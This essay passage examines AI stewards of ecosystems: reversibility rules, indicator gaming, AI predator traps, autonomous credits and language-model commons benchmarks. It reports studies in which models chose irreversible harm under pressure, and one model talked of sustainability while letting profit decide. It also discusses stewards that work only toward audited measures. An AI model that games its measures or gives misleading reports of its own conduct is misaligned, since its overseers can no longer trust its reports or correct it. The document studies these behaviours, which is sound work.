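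Stephen Gardiner defended a narrower version in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He thought it reasonable to guard against the worst case when people lack reliable probabilities, care little about the extra gain from taking the risk, and have an alternative that avoids an unacceptable worst case. This principle might count against a release meant to make a river slightly prettier, but it doesn't apply to one meant to save a species from extinction, because that gain matters a great deal.

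Expected-value reasoning handles extinction on both sides, but somebody has to supply the numbers. In the insect example, if p is the chance that the insect is safe, and p is at least one half, waiting is better when

c < 10(1 − p) / p

The limit is about 6.7 when p is 0.6, but only 1.1 when p is 0.9. An official who feels fairly sure will therefore release the insect at once, even if little evidence supports that confidence. Officials can at least consult a century of earlier insect releases, but they would have no such record for a first gene drive in wild rats.

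Option value supports some of the caution in the precautionary principle without preventing action altogether. Suppose the official believes that p is 0.6 and it is really 0.45. Releasing now is then worth −1 on average. If waiting reduces the benefit of a successful release by 3, to 7, then waiting is worth 0.45 × 7, or about 3.2, because the tests will catch the mistake. So a delay that does little harm is valuable partly because the official's probabilities may be wrong. When delay does more harm, precaution needs some other justification, and it is often hard to find one that doesn't apply equally to protecting the species that will die out in the meantime.

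### What a reversibility rule would have allowed

AI researchers have similar reasons to worry about irreversible steps. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, observes that correcting a mistaken reward function is useless if the agent has already made the right goal unattainable. Turner also describes a game in which a person tells the AI its objective only later, so in the meantime the AI does best by acting well on average across a range of plausible objectives. As with option value in conservation, the AI benefits from keeping options open until it learns more, in this case about what people want.

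The simplest way to put this into a steward's instructions is to grade its permissions. It might do by itself anything that it could undo within a season, ask a person before doing anything that would take years to undo, and only recommend steps that nobody could undo. Here is how that rule would probably have worked in the conservation cases:

| Step | Likely grade beforehand | What the rule would have done |
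|---|---|---|
| Removing Macquarie's cats | Nobody would ever put them back | Left the decision to people, who would probably have approved it |
| Releasing the tamarisk beetle | Irreversible once it breeds | Left the decision to officials, who did approve it |
| Spraying one patch of hybrid *Spartina* | Reversible by replanting | Let the steward go ahead |
| Releasing tagged tortoises | Reversible while people can find them | Let the steward go ahead, or ask first |
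| Releasing a few rats with an unlimited gene drive | Irreversible, despite the small number | Left the decision to people |

The rule works well for the tortoises and the gene drive. It would have changed little for the cats and the beetle, because people made those decisions anyway and the surprises came from something they hadn't foreseen or had underrated. Asking a person adds judgement and responsibility but can't supply knowledge that nobody has.

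Applied to the *Spartina*, the rule would have done harm. Each patch is easy to replant, but a steward that sprayed every patch in the same year would have left the rails without shelter. The loss of a local population might be permanent even though every step was reversible. The owners would have to grade the whole programme and limit how much the steward may clear in a given period.

A worse failure came thirty years earlier, when the Army Corps planted Atlantic cordgrass. A steward could reasonably have rated the planting as reversible, since anyone can dig up a row of grass. The pollen made it irreversible, and nobody was watching for that. More elaborate measures, such as relative reachability, which counts the states an agent can no longer bring about, have the same limitation. They detect a lost option only if the designer's model contains it, so a model in which the two grasses never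 cross would have shown no loss.

The grade can also change with technology. When planning for the removal of Macquarie's rodents began, the largest island cleared of ship rats covered about 1,000 hectares, according to Springer. Macquarie covers nearly 13,000. A cautious ecologist in 1990 would have called its rats permanent, but by 2014 they were gone. The steward shouldn't rely on later advances to make a change reversible, since this eradication took years of planning and about 25 million dollars. Its owners should still review old grades periodically.

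Most graded rules also apply only to what the steward does. If the steward needs permission to release an insect but not to wait, a species can die out while the request is pending, even though the steward has followed every rule. The owners could ask it to grade waiting in the same way as acting, and to state with each request the date after which approval would come too late to help. As with forecasts of decline, someone other than the steward should check the date.

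To avoid mistaking irreversible steps for reversible ones, the owners could treat anything that can breed, spread or cross with something already on the site as irreversible until someone has shown, on a similar site, that it can be removed. This rule would have classed both the cordgrass and the beetle as irreversible. It would also apply to nearly all the seed that restorers sow, so the owners would need a list of local native plants that the steward may use without asking, and an ecologist to keep the list up to date.

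## What goes wrong when the target becomes a number?

Rules about irreversible steps limit what a steward may do by itself, but its owners also have to judge the rest of its work. In all but the smallest forests, they will do so mostly through indicators. An indicator can track a forest's condition well for years and then stop doing so once somebody's pay, or an AI system's reward, depends on it. This is Goodhart's law, named after Charles Goodhart, the economist who described the problem in British monetary policy in 1975. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) cites the better-known version by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, which is roughly that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

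Suppose a government pays landowners for every hectare of tree cover. One owner plants eucalyptus, which counts as cover although few of the local forest animals can live in it, so the indicator doesn't capture what matters. Another has the guards who kept out hunters plant trees instead, which moves effort to what the government counts. A third manipulates the count by reporting trees that don't exist. A map of tree species would expose the eucalyptus but wouldn't bring back the guards, so a government that wants to repair the scheme has to find out which of these has happened.

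Manipulation has happened in practice. In 2004, officials at Sariska, a tiger reserve in the Indian state of Rajasthan, reported at least 16 tigers. By early 2005 nobody could find any, because poachers had killed them. A government task force found that the reserve's official totals had been higher than its field staff's counts for several years. Exaggeration is even easier with biodiversity offsets, because the credit depends on a forecast.

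### Counting trees

The Bonn Challenge is an international effort to bring 350 million hectares of deforested and degraded land under restoration by 2030. In *Restoring natural forests is the best way to remove atmospheric carbon* (2019), Simon Lewis and colleagues examined how tropical and subtropical countries planned to use land they had pledged under this and similar schemes. Where countries had published plans, plantations made up 45 per cent of the area, natural regrowth 34 per cent, and agroforestry, which mixes trees with crops, 21 per cent. Growers usually cut such plantations every decade or so, and most of the carbon soon returns to the air. Lewis and colleagues calculated that natural forests would store about 40 times as much carbon as plantations by 2100. Nearly half of the planned area could therefore count in full towards the pledges while doing little for the climate.

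Pledges under the Bonn Challenge have since reached about 210 million hectares. That figure is the total area promised, so it doesn't show what people planted, if anything. Planting more trees can also be the wrong goal. Catherine Parr and colleagues reported in 2024 that about half of the African tree-planting projects they reviewed were in savannas, which are naturally grassy and lose many of their plants and animals under dense shade. Nearly 60 per cent of the projects used non-native trees.

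Funding seems to affect how restorers check their work. In *Technology should support, not sideline, locally driven conservation and restoration monitoring*, Werden, Löfqvist and colleagues analysed survey data on 130 intermediary organisations for reforestation projects. Of those that relied mainly on market funding, such as corporate sponsorship or carbon credits, 56 per cent used satellites or other remote sensing to verify results, compared with 38 per cent of those that relied on grants, government money or endowments. The gap was about 14 percentage points among organisations that began reforesting in 2005 and 38 points among those that began around 2025.

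This evidence is only suggestive. The researchers describe a trend over two decades, but they compared older and newer organisations in a single survey. The difference between the two groups' trends narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.056), and only 70 of the 130 organisations answered the survey directly. Market-funded organisations may also work over larger areas, where satellites make more sense. Fewer than 2 per cent of organisations in either group relied on remote sensing alone.

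Satellites measure tree cover directly and estimate carbon from the shape of the canopy, but they can't reliably detect selective logging, grazing livestock or the hunting of animals that spread seeds. A forest without its monkeys and large birds can look healthy from above for decades while some of its trees fail to spread. Werden and colleagues point out that a new fund led by Brazil, the Tropical Forest Forever Facility, links payments in up to 74 countries to forest cover measured by satellite. These payments may well slow deforestation, which satellites detect better than anyone on the ground can, but they would give governments no extra reason to stop the hunting.

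### How the objective changes the map

Planning software makes the effect of choosing one number unusually easy to see, because users can change the objective and rerun the plan. CAPTAIN is a reinforcement-learning system for choosing which land to protect or restore. It simulates a landscape, including its species, human damage and rate of recovery, and learns to pick the areas that score best on the user's objective within a budget.

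*Using artificial intelligence to optimize ecological restoration for climate and biodiversity*, a 2025 preprint, applied CAPTAIN to the plants of the Atlantic Forest in eastern South America. According to the published version, the priorities for carbon and biodiversity differed substantially in a scenario with 30 per cent restoration, and plans that put carbon first favoured long, unbroken stretches of coast. The preprint reports that giving biodiversity a low or moderate weight produced disproportionate gains for threatened species, with a relatively small reduction in carbon.

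An invented example shows how a small weight can have a large effect. A planner can restore two of five parcels of land, each with different threatened species.

| Parcel | Carbon stored (thousand tonnes) | Threatened species helped | Cost (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, coast | 100 | 2 | 5 |
| B, coast | 95 | 3 | 4 |
| C, hills | 88 | 12 | 6 |
| D, inland valley | 60 | 15 | 7 |
| E, old pasture | 50 | 4 | 1 |

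A planner who counts only carbon will choose A and B, which store 195,000 tonnes and help 5 species. If the planner also values each species as much as a thousand tonnes of carbon, C replaces B, and the plan stores 188,000 tonnes and helps 14 species. This gives up less than 4 per cent of the carbon and nearly triples the number of species helped. A planner who counts only species will choose C and D, which help 27 species but store 148,000 tonnes. The cheapest plan is B and E, which costs 5 million dollars and helps 7 species. The small weight on species makes a large difference because C stores nearly as much carbon as the best parcels. If C stored only 60,000 tonnes, the same weight would not have changed the plan.

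The preprint also proposes a way to value biodiversity credits relative to carbon credits, so that restorers could sell both and afford to work on land that carbon credits alone would not pay for. The ratio between the two prices would then act as the weight on species, and whoever set the prices would largely decide which land recovered. This calls for care, because in an earlier study with CAPTAIN, Daniele Silvestro and colleagues (2022) found that a policy trained to maximise the protected area protected more land but lost more species than a policy trained to save species.

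### A better trap that kills more birds

Owners can also choose the wrong number when they measure the AI system itself. The weka is a flightless New Zealand bird vulnerable to rats and other predators. Godsoe and Postlethwaite (2025) modelled traps that use AI to recognise what has walked in. The traps can make two kinds of error, releasing a rat that the software mistakes for a weka or killing a weka that it mistakes for a rat.

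The first trap was cautious, releasing 70 per cent of the rats and killing 1 per cent of the weka that entered it. It led to far fewer rats and slightly more weka than no trapping. As the trap's recognition of rats improved, rats at first declined further and weka increased. With further improvement, both species suddenly died out, although the software made no more mistakes about weka than before.

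The cause is the time a trap takes to reset. While rats are common, the traps are often full, and a full trap can't kill a weka. If a trap makes k catches per night when armed and is then out of action for T nights, the share of nights on which it is armed is

1 / (1 + Tk)

Here are some invented figures for traps that stay out of action for 20 nights after each catch:

| | Cautious trap | Improved trap |
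|---|---|---|
| Share of rats recognised | 30% | 90% |
| Rats entering an armed trap per night | 1 | 0.05 |
| Weka entering an armed trap per night | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share of weka mistaken for rats | 1% | 1% |
| Share of nights armed | 14% | 50% |
| Weka killed each year by 100 traps | 26 | 91 |

If births exceeded other deaths by 60 a year, the weka would increase with the cautious traps and decline with the improved ones. The real model also includes the benefit to weka of having fewer rats, which is why weka numbers rise at first. Reducing the share of weka misidentified to 0.1 per cent would cut trap deaths to about 10 a year. *When does management using artificial intelligence lead to unintended consequences?* (2026) concludes that only an extremely low rate of false identifications avoids extinction.

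Field reports are more reassuring. On Waiheke Island, near Auckland, one AI trap fires only after identifying a target three times, usually with about 95 per cent confidence. In Predator Free NZ's *Can AI help catch the last stoat?*, the local stoat operations manager says the trap has never mistaken a weka for a target, even while it was learning. But a trap with a 1 per cent error rate would still have about a one in twenty chance of making no errors in 300 visits. To rule out a rate of one in a thousand with the same confidence, the operators would need about 3,000 visits without a mistake. Requiring three identifications also helps less than it seems to, because software that misidentifies a muddy weka once may do so again a second later.

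Another trap arms by default at 80 per cent certainty and has a second mechanism to lock out protected birds. Predator Free NZ's *Next-gen traps built for NZ’s toughest terrain* reports that a team put out unarmed traps for a year to see whether kea, the local mountain parrots, would be at risk, and recorded no interactions. This suggests that kea leave the trap alone, but it doesn't test whether the software would recognise a kea that did interact with it.

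New Zealand's Department of Conservation (DOC) began setting up its first AI trap network in March 2026, around huts on the Heaphy Track. The traps will need checking only once a year, whereas existing types need a visit every month or every four months (DOC, 2026). Fewer visits save work, but they also give rangers far fewer chances to notice a decline in weka. A manager who counted weka as well as dead rats could turn the traps off in time.

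### Payments with no person involved

Payment schemes can act on a much larger scale than traps, because they can change what thousands of landowners do. Companies can buy biodiversity credits, which certify an improvement in nature that would not have happened otherwise. By September 2023, there were 34 initiatives to create them. Verifying the credits in the field is expensive, and buyers have reasons to distrust sellers. Mongabay's *For scandal-ridden carbon credit industry, Amazon restoration offers redemption* (2025) describes a 2024 police raid on Brazil's largest producer of carbon credits as the low point of a long reputational crisis. Automatic measurement may seem to solve both problems.

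In *Autonomous biodiversity credits on the horizon?*, Millard, Barzin and colleagues warn about credits that would combine an AI agent, a financial model fed by remote sensing, and software that pays as soon as the data meet a preset condition, with nobody checking any step. They say such credits "do not yet exist", but think some are in development. In their search, two biodiversity schemes, MERIT and GainForest, appeared to link remote monitoring to automatic payment, but none of the schemes they found used AI agents to gather data.

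Their main worry is that a credit scheme could do harm that no one can stop. This differs from Goodhart's law, and they say it would remain even if the credits tracked a universally accepted measure of biodiversity. Suppose satellites confirm that forest is growing back on a farm and the software pays the farmer. If speculators push up the price of the credit, other farmers may let their fields grow over too, and food prices may rise. A government could correct this in an ordinary scheme, but it may be unable to if the software runs on a scattered network of computers, as cryptocurrencies do. In the worst case they describe, the only remedy would be to cut off everyone's access to the satellite data.

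That outcome also depends on someone continuing to pay for the credits, and a government that had made companies buy them could repeal the law. Millard and colleagues reply that credits might still be issued, but credits that nobody wants would give farmers little reason to give up their crops. They acknowledge that forests grow and land changes hands slowly, which should limit sudden swings, and that autonomous credits are more speculative politically and economically than technically. The safeguards they propose are a small burden compared with the possible harm. Developers would keep the power to cancel a credit, a person would take part in at least one stage, and regulators would prohibit specified bad outcomes, such as large uniform plantations. Such a ban needs care, because the software would have to recognise a uniform plantation using another number that landowners could try to get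 round.

### Language models as managers

Researchers have begun to test whether language models can manage a resource that can run out. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month they privately choose their catches and then talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-tonne limit, so the group can take 50 tonnes a month from a full lake indefinitely. If the stock falls below 5 tonnes, the fishery collapses. Another version replaces the fish with pasture, and a third uses clean river water.

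Piatti and colleagues tested whether groups of AI models could keep a shared resource going for twelve months. The best of the 15 models, GPT-4o, succeeded in 53.3 per cent of runs, and most never did. Letting the models talk to each other reduced overuse by 21 per cent, and they lasted longer when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everybody acted as they did. These models are now far out of date, but the scoring is still a good example, because the researchers reported survival, total catch, efficiency, equality and overuse separately. They thought no single number could describe how a group was doing.

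A later version of the fishery shows what a single number can hide. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let agents write rules as short programs, vote on them and live under the results. Rehm tested eight models, none among the year's strongest. Each agent needed seven units of fish a round, and the main score was the share of runs in which the fishery lasted twelve rounds and nobody starved. When fish were plentiful, rule-making raised that share from 52.5 to 75 per cent, although the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When the lake shrank until it could support only four of the five agents, rule-making raised the share only from zero to 2.5 per cent.

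Two changes each raised the success rate from 2.5 per cent to 27.5 per cent, or 11 runs out of 40. One let the agents reason at length, and the other gave the community a reserve of 100 units at the start. In all 11 successes with longer reasoning, the agents had expelled members. In ten of the 11 successes with a reserve, all five agents were still there at the end. Rehm's score is the same for both outcomes because nobody starved in either, as Rehm points out. An owner who saw only the score would have no reason to prefer the reserve.

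Agents may also harm themselves by following a narrow objective. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, had four copies of a GPT, Gemini or Grok model share a store of renewable energy. Each agent was told to keep its own electricity running, and the agents couldn't communicate. They preserved the store when demand was no higher than its maximum refill rate. When demand was 20 per cent above that, their early requests averaged 1.21 times the refill rate, and the store fell below its most productive level within five to seven rounds. A calculation showed that four purely selfish but patient users would have kept the store going. The lack of an instruction to protect the store therefore can't fully explain the result, since the agents' own later supply depended on it. They might have done better if they could have talked, as the GovSim agents did.

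Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested whether it helps to tell a model how much is enough. They used two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, with ten runs of 100 steps for each of four tests. In one test, the model had to keep a quantity near 100 while random events pushed it up and down, with penalties if the quantity strayed more than 10 either way. Both models mostly succeeded. With two such quantities, they often did well for dozens of steps and then began to drive one of them upwards. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept adding to a quantity until it was almost 11,000 above its target, although every step increased the penalty. A third test rewarded the model for building up two totals evenly, with less reward for each further unit, and both models tended to put everything into one. A hint in the instructions helped but didn't prevent the failure.

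In the remaining test, which used a renewable resource like GovSim's, GPT-4o mini took too little and Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much. Pihlakas and Kuriakose catalogued kinds of failure but did not report how often each occurred, so their results can't be used to predict what a current model would do. They show that writing a range into the instructions does not guarantee that the agent will stay within it.

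*Beyond the greenwash* (Northen and Wang, 2026) tested 21 current models on management decisions under six levels of pressure, including an instruction to treat one metric as the only objective, a threat to switch the model off and an order to ignore side effects. In 22 of the 40 scenarios, one option did irreversible harm for a short-term gain. Each model's score is a weighted average of how often it chose that option, from 0 for never to 1 for always. Scores ranged from 0 to 0.927. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 scored 0, and the next five lowest scores were between 0.114 and 0.232.

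They report the effect of each level of pressure on an older open model, Qwen3-30B. It never chose the harmful option without pressure, but did so in 9 per cent of cases when one metric was the sole objective and in 77 per cent at the highest pressure. When they told it to speak warmly about sustainability but let the business figure decide, it chose the harmful option 91 per cent of the time with no other pressure, and an owner who judged it by its reports would have thought it was committed to sustainability.

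These scores come from one run per model, and changing only the software library moved Qwen's score from 0.250 to 0.196. Northen and Wang also warn that Claude models helped to write the scenarios, which might favour other Claude models. But the scores range from 0 to 0.927, a spread much too large for either problem to explain entirely, so owners have good reason to test a model under pressure before putting it in charge of anything.

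### What the remedies cost

The simplest protection is to use several indicators and set a minimum for each. A stream can score well on the Index of Biotic Integrity even though some of its fish have tumours, and a separate limit on diseased fish would catch that. In the five-parcel example, a planner who maximised carbon but had to help at least 10 species would choose A and C, without anyone having to decide how many tonnes of carbon a species is worth. But the planner would have no reason to help an eleventh species. And if the minimum were 28 species, no pair of parcels could meet it, so people would have to argue about priorities after all. Each extra indicator also has to be measured, usually by someone on foot.

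A target range is better than a goal of maximizing when too much of something does harm. A manager who has to keep deer between 5 and 10 per square kilometre has no reason to aim for 40. Where more is always better, Pihlakas and Kuriakose favour rewards that grow more slowly as the amount of each thing rises. Suppose a steward has 10 units of effort to divide between birds and fish. If the reward is the sum of the two, putting all 10 into birds scores the same as an even split. If the reward is ln(1 + birds) + ln(1 + fish), the even split scores 3.58 and the all-bird plan scores 2.40.

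Ecologists often don't know where the ends of a range should be. Fixed limits can also do harm, because a steward that kept a river within them all year would stop the floods that willows and many fish need. The owners could allow for floods by setting a range for how often the river leaves its banks, but they would need decades of records to do it well. A range in the reward also doesn't help much if the steward ignores it, so the owners would want a separate program that blocks or reports any action outside the limits.

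Minimums and ranges both leave the steward free to neglect whatever isn't on the list. Owners can reduce this by keeping some measures secret, or by choosing at random which ones to check. If there are 12 indicators and the owners draw three each year after the season has ended, a steward that has neglected four of the 12 has about a 25 per cent chance of escaping notice that year. A steward that has neglected only one has a 75 per cent chance, which falls to 24 per cent over five years. Random checks make it harder for the steward to work only on what will be measured, but the owners will measure each indicator only once every four years on average, which is too seldom to reveal most trends.

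Secrecy also has drawbacks. Northen and Wang withheld their scenarios so that developers couldn't train models on them, and they acknowledge that this makes their results harder to reproduce. If a forest's owners hid the standards by which they judged its steward, neighbours couldn't see or object to them. The owners would also have to keep inventing new measures, because each time they corrected the steward for failing a hidden one, they would reveal something about it.

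None of this catches a false report unless somebody goes and looks. A field audit is the most direct check on manipulation, and it can also find things nobody thought to list, such as snares or a smell of diesel. It need not cost more than technology. Werden and colleagues found that one laser survey of 130 hectares in Indonesia cost about 12,100 dollars before the crew's travel, enough to employ a local field technician for 13 to 60 months, depending on the wage. In Panama, recording birds at 64 sites with automatic devices cost 105,028 dollars, about 20 per cent more than sending people to count them. These are only two cases, and no field team could watch the whole Amazon every week. But cheap local crews can be accurate. In the Darién region of Panama, an Indigenous-led project trained 24 technicians, whose measurements of 30 one-hectare plots gave reliable estimates of the weight of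 the vegetation.

An audit of 30 randomly chosen plots usually finds common failures but usually misses rare ones. If a tenth of a steward's plots have failed, the audit will find at least one failure 96 per cent of the time. If one plot in a hundred has failed, it will find none about three times in four. Mistakes with weka are among these rarer failures. The owners also have to select the plots themselves and keep the list from the steward until the day of the visit, or the steward may learn to look after only those 30 plots.

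## Whose flourishing counts, and who may change the target?

A field audit can show whether a steward has met its target, but not whose good the target serves. "Keep this forest well" might mean the good of each animal, each species, the forest as a whole or the people who live there, and a plan that helps one of these can harm another. An American plan to shoot one kind of owl to save another is one of the hardest current cases.

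### Killing one owl to save another

The northern spotted owl lives in old conifer forest from British Columbia to northern California. Loggers cut most of that forest, and the US government listed the owl as threatened in 1990. Meanwhile barred owls, which are larger and less fussy about food, had spread west from eastern North America and were taking over the spotted owls' territories. By 2018, seven of eleven long-term study areas had no more than 35 per cent of the spotted owls they had in 1995.

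In August 2024 the US Fish and Wildlife Service approved a plan to kill up to about 450,000 barred owls over 30 years in Washington, Oregon and California. That averages 15,000 a year, which the Service estimates is less than 0.5 per cent of all barred owls. Trained shooters would attract the birds with recorded calls, and the public could not take part.

The Service had good evidence that shooting barred owls can help spotted owls. David Wiens and colleagues (2021) removed 2,485 barred owls from parts of five study areas and left other parts alone. Spotted owls then declined by 0.2 per cent a year in the parts with removal and by 12.1 per cent a year in the others. At those rates, 100 spotted owls would become about 98 after ten years with shooting and 28 without it. But the shooting only held numbers steady, and barred owls fly in from the surrounding forest, so people would have to keep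 shooting for decades while old forest grows back.

Animal-protection groups object that the killing would never end, that shooters might mistake one owl for the other in the dark, and that the cost could reach $1.35 billion, assuming $3,000 a bird for the full 450,000. They also say that barred owls came west on their own. The owls may have followed trees that settlers planted or protected from fire on the Great Plains, though the evidence is indirect. Whether settlers helped them spread matters to a manager who uses a baseline from before European settlement, but it doesn't change what happens to the spotted owl.

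In October 2025 the Senate voted 72 to 25 against a resolution to cancel the plan. A timber industry group had lobbied to keep it because federal logging plans in western Oregon relied on the cull. The plan was still in force at the start of 2026, with lawsuits against it pending. It permits the killing without requiring or funding it, and in 2025 the government cancelled some of the grants that would have paid for it in California, so actual deaths may be far below the maximum.

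People who agree on all of this can still disagree about the cull. If every owl counts equally, the cull looks indefensible, since it could kill many times more owls than there are spotted owls alive. It looks better if species are what count, because the spotted owl survives and the barred owl is barely affected as a species. The effect on the whole forest is less clear. Barred owls live at higher densities and eat salamanders and crayfish that spotted owls rarely eat, so replacing spotted owls with barred owls may also change the streams and the forest floor.

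### Compassion for individuals

In *Summoning compassion to address the challenges of conservation* (2018), Wallach, Bekoff and colleagues argued that conservationists had wrongly left individual animals out of their ethics. Their approach, compassionate conservation, has four tenets: do no harm, individuals matter, inclusivity (animals count whether native or introduced, common or rare) and peaceful coexistence. They base it on virtue ethics, in which the right act is what a person of good character would do, so even a large benefit to a species does not automatically excuse cruelty to its competitors.

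They also argue on practical grounds that many culls achieve little, or that nobody checks whether they work. In Australia, 68 per cent of programmes to cull medium-sized and large mammals monitored neither the animals being killed nor the species the culls were meant to help. In Canada, people killed more than 1,000 wolves between 2005 and 2014 to protect caribou, although the main threat to the caribou was industry. Wallach and colleagues would rather protect top predators, which can keep smaller introduced predators in check without poison. This is a strong case against careless killing, but it doesn't apply to the owls, because the Wiens team ran a proper experiment.

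*The fatal flaws of compassionate conservation* (Just Conservation, 2019), by Meera Anna Oommen and ten colleagues, replied that compassion can include killing an animal humanely to save a threatened species or a human life. Oommen's group thought compassionate conservation judged actions with too little regard for their results, and that people who live beside dangerous animals would be harmed. Wallach's group had praised India for combining animal protection with the survival of its large carnivores. Oommen's group answered that nearly 80 per cent of Indians over 15 eat meat, that mobs have lynched people accused of killing cows, and that India still limits the culling of stray dogs despite about 20,000 rabies deaths a year. The point about harm to people is fair, but the dogs are a weaker example because vaccinating them has controlled rabies better than killing them.

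The critics also overstated the position of Wallach's group when they said it opposed killing for any reason. The original essay opposes intentional and unnecessary harm. It admits that some conflicts have no solution that spares both individuals and species, and says only that a compassionate person will endure the anguish of choosing. That is honest, but it gives a manager no way to choose. *Recognizing animal personhood in compassionate conservation* (Wallach 2020) later attributed the objections to human exceptionalism, the belief that people have a separate and higher moral status. This can't explain the dispute over the owls, which weighs the interests of birds against those of other birds.

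*The Virtue of Compassion in Conservation* argues that conservationists often face tragic situations, in which compassion itself may lead them to support some harmful policies. William Lynn, an ethicist who led discussions about the owls for the Fish and Wildlife Service, reached a similar view and called the experimental removals a "sad good". This position seems the most defensible form of compassionate conservation. It permits the cull but also obliges the government to look for gentler methods and to stop if the spotted owls don't benefit.

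### Should wild animals' suffering be a target?

Some philosophers go further and argue that people should try to reduce the suffering of wild animals whatever its cause. Oscar Horta points out that most animals produce far more young than can survive. A large female cod may release several million eggs in a year, and in a stable population only about two of all her offspring live to breed. If the young can suffer, and most die badly from hunger or predators after a short life, a flourishing sea may contain more suffering than pleasure.

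Each "if" is uncertain. Nobody knows, for example, whether a fish larva feels anything. In 1995 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng published a model that seemed to show that suffering exceeds enjoyment in nature. In 2019 Zach Groff and Ng found an error in the model and withdrew that conclusion. Most advocates now ask for research and modest steps, such as vaccines or contraception for wildlife.

Reducing suffering would be a dangerous main target for an AI steward. If the steward's reward only penalizes suffering, a bay with no animals gets the highest possible score. A reward that also counted pleasure would still depend on guesses about the inner lives of larvae. Counting suffering also makes the owl case harder to judge, because each owl that is shot would have killed hundreds of voles and squirrels. Reducing suffering works better as a secondary rule. When two methods protect a species equally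 well, the steward should use the less painful one. Public anger over starving animals at the Dutch reserve of Oostvaardersplassen suggests that many people already want a rule like this.

### Who sets targets now

Evidence can't settle whose good should come first, so it matters who decides. American fisheries law divides the decision between a scientific committee, which recommends how much fishing a stock can sustain, and a regional council, which includes people from the industry and sets the catch at or below that level. Ray Hilborn and colleagues (2020) found that fish stocks with scientific assessments were increasing on average, and that those under stricter management were doing better. Richer countries tend to have both stricter management and other advantages, so management may not explain all of the difference.

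Consultation gives more people a say, but it can be very slow. The New Zealand government and Māori tribes agreed on a vision for the Waikato River as part of a settlement of historical grievances. The regional council then spent 14 years on a plan to limit nitrogen, phosphorus, sediment and bacteria, as the first step towards an 80-year goal that includes making the whole river safe for gathering food. According to RMLA's *Final Environment Court decision issued on Waikato Regional Council Plan Change 1* (2026), the plan drew 24 appeals on more than 1,000 points before the court ruled on 8 June 2026. That August the national government moved to delay part of the plan until 2032. Waikato Regional Council said in *Council responds to Government's RMA announcement* that people operating lawfully could carry on until then. In Waikato-Tainui's *Visionless Govt Dismissed Rule of Law Again* (2026),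 the tribal chair Tukoroirangi Morgan accused the government of putting politics ahead of the rivers' health. The government could put off the work without changing the target that the tribes had helped to set.

Some countries have gone further and recognised rivers as legal persons or living entities, usually with guardians to represent them. *Reimagining riverine rights* (Choi, 2025) and *Case study report on rights of rivers in practice* (Rodríguez-Blásquez, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describe four quite different arrangements.

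| River | Who speaks for it | Powers and money | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whanganui, New Zealand (2017 law) | Two people, one from the Whanganui tribes and one from the government | Broad legal powers and a fund of NZ$30 million | Nobody has published a proper evaluation |
| Atrato, Colombia (2016 ruling) | The environment ministry and 14 community guardians | Community guardians influence decisions but control no budget | Mining has affected about 50,000 more hectares |
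| Turag, Bangladesh (2019 ruling) | A national commission, for this and all other rivers | Advice only, on about US$400,000 a year | Little change; the commission withheld a list of 37,000 illegal occupiers |
| Yarra, Australia (2017 law) | An independent council, including at least two Traditional Owners | Advice to the minister and reports to parliament | Agencies cooperate more; too early to judge the river |

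On the Whanganui, the law has mainly changed whom people consult. KSL TV's *New Zealand river's personhood status offers hope to Māori, against river's degradation* reports that the local council planned a cycle bridge as usual, not realising that it now had to consult the tribe first. For *Legal personhood of the Whanganui Awa* (2021), Emily Ireland interviewed seven people whose work affected the river. Planners were consulting the tribes earlier and thinking harder about effects on the river, but an official from the Department of Conservation said that little had changed in restoration work. Seven interviews, four years after the law was passed, can't show much about its effect on water or fish. A strategy group with up to 17 members, only four of them from government, has since written a plan for the river, which may matter more than the legal status.

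The Atrato figure comes from a single interview and doesn't prove that the ruling failed, because illegal mining might have spread even faster without it. But it does show that recognition alone couldn't stop the miners. Guardians may do better against a company that needs a permit, because a court can cancel it. Ecuador's Constitutional Court stopped mining exploration in the Los Cedros cloud forest this way in 2021, but cancelling permits wouldn't stop miners who operate without them.

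The best evidence for giving local people authority comes from Brazil. Kathryn Baragwanath and Ella Bayi (2020) compared land on either side of the borders of Indigenous territories. Deforestation fell inside territories after their people received full collective property rights, but they found no such effect where the legal process was incomplete. Full rights let communities call on the state to remove intruders, which the guardians of the Turag can't do.

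### Power over the reward function

An AI steward could move some of this authority to people nobody thinks of as guardians. *Power and Accountability in Reinforcement Learning Applications to Environmental Policy* (Chapman, Scoville and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three kinds of power. Decision-making power lets someone choose an objective that favours one group. Agenda-setting power lets someone determine which objectives and options others can consider. "World-making" power, the least visible, shapes what everyone takes to be the facts of the problem, such as which parts of the ecosystem the model contains.

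Their example is a fishery like the one that Lapeyrolerie's team simulated, where the agent sees only the size of the stock. A designer could also show it the species that eat the fish, or the villages that depend on the fishery, and could let it close particular areas for part of the year instead of setting a quota. Each version would lead to a different policy, and the fishers might never learn that the designer had made a choice.

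The optimal rule for that simulated fishery allows no catch in some years. A company with boats in five fisheries can wait out those years, but a village with one fishery may go hungry or sell its boats. If the reward is based only on tonnes caught, both cases score the same.

Chapman and colleagues admit that officials and modellers have always had some of this power. They argue that a learned policy makes the power harder to challenge, because it is hard to find out why the policy set a particular quota, and that technology companies gain influence by owning the data and software even when elected officials make the final decision. They also expect blame to be hard to assign, because fishers claiming negligence would usually have to show that the developer could have foreseen the harm, and the developer could reply that the policy came from training. That defence is weaker if someone could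 have tested the policy in simulation before using it. A language-model steward may have no reward function written for its fishery, but its developer has still shaped how it interprets "well".

They recommend involving local people in defining the problem, keeping the data and code open, and settling in advance who is responsible. Work on restoration suggests what involving local people would require. Tofighi-Niaki (2025), in *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence in locally led nature restoration*, assessed what AI tools could do for community projects. According to IIED, the development institute that commissioned the study, it reviewed 68 tools (*Can AI support locally-led nature restoration?*, 2026). The tools could help people identify species, get farming advice in their own language and apply for grants. But many community groups lack laptops or a reliable connection. Drones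 used to count trees can also be used to watch people, and groups that contribute knowledge may lose control of it.

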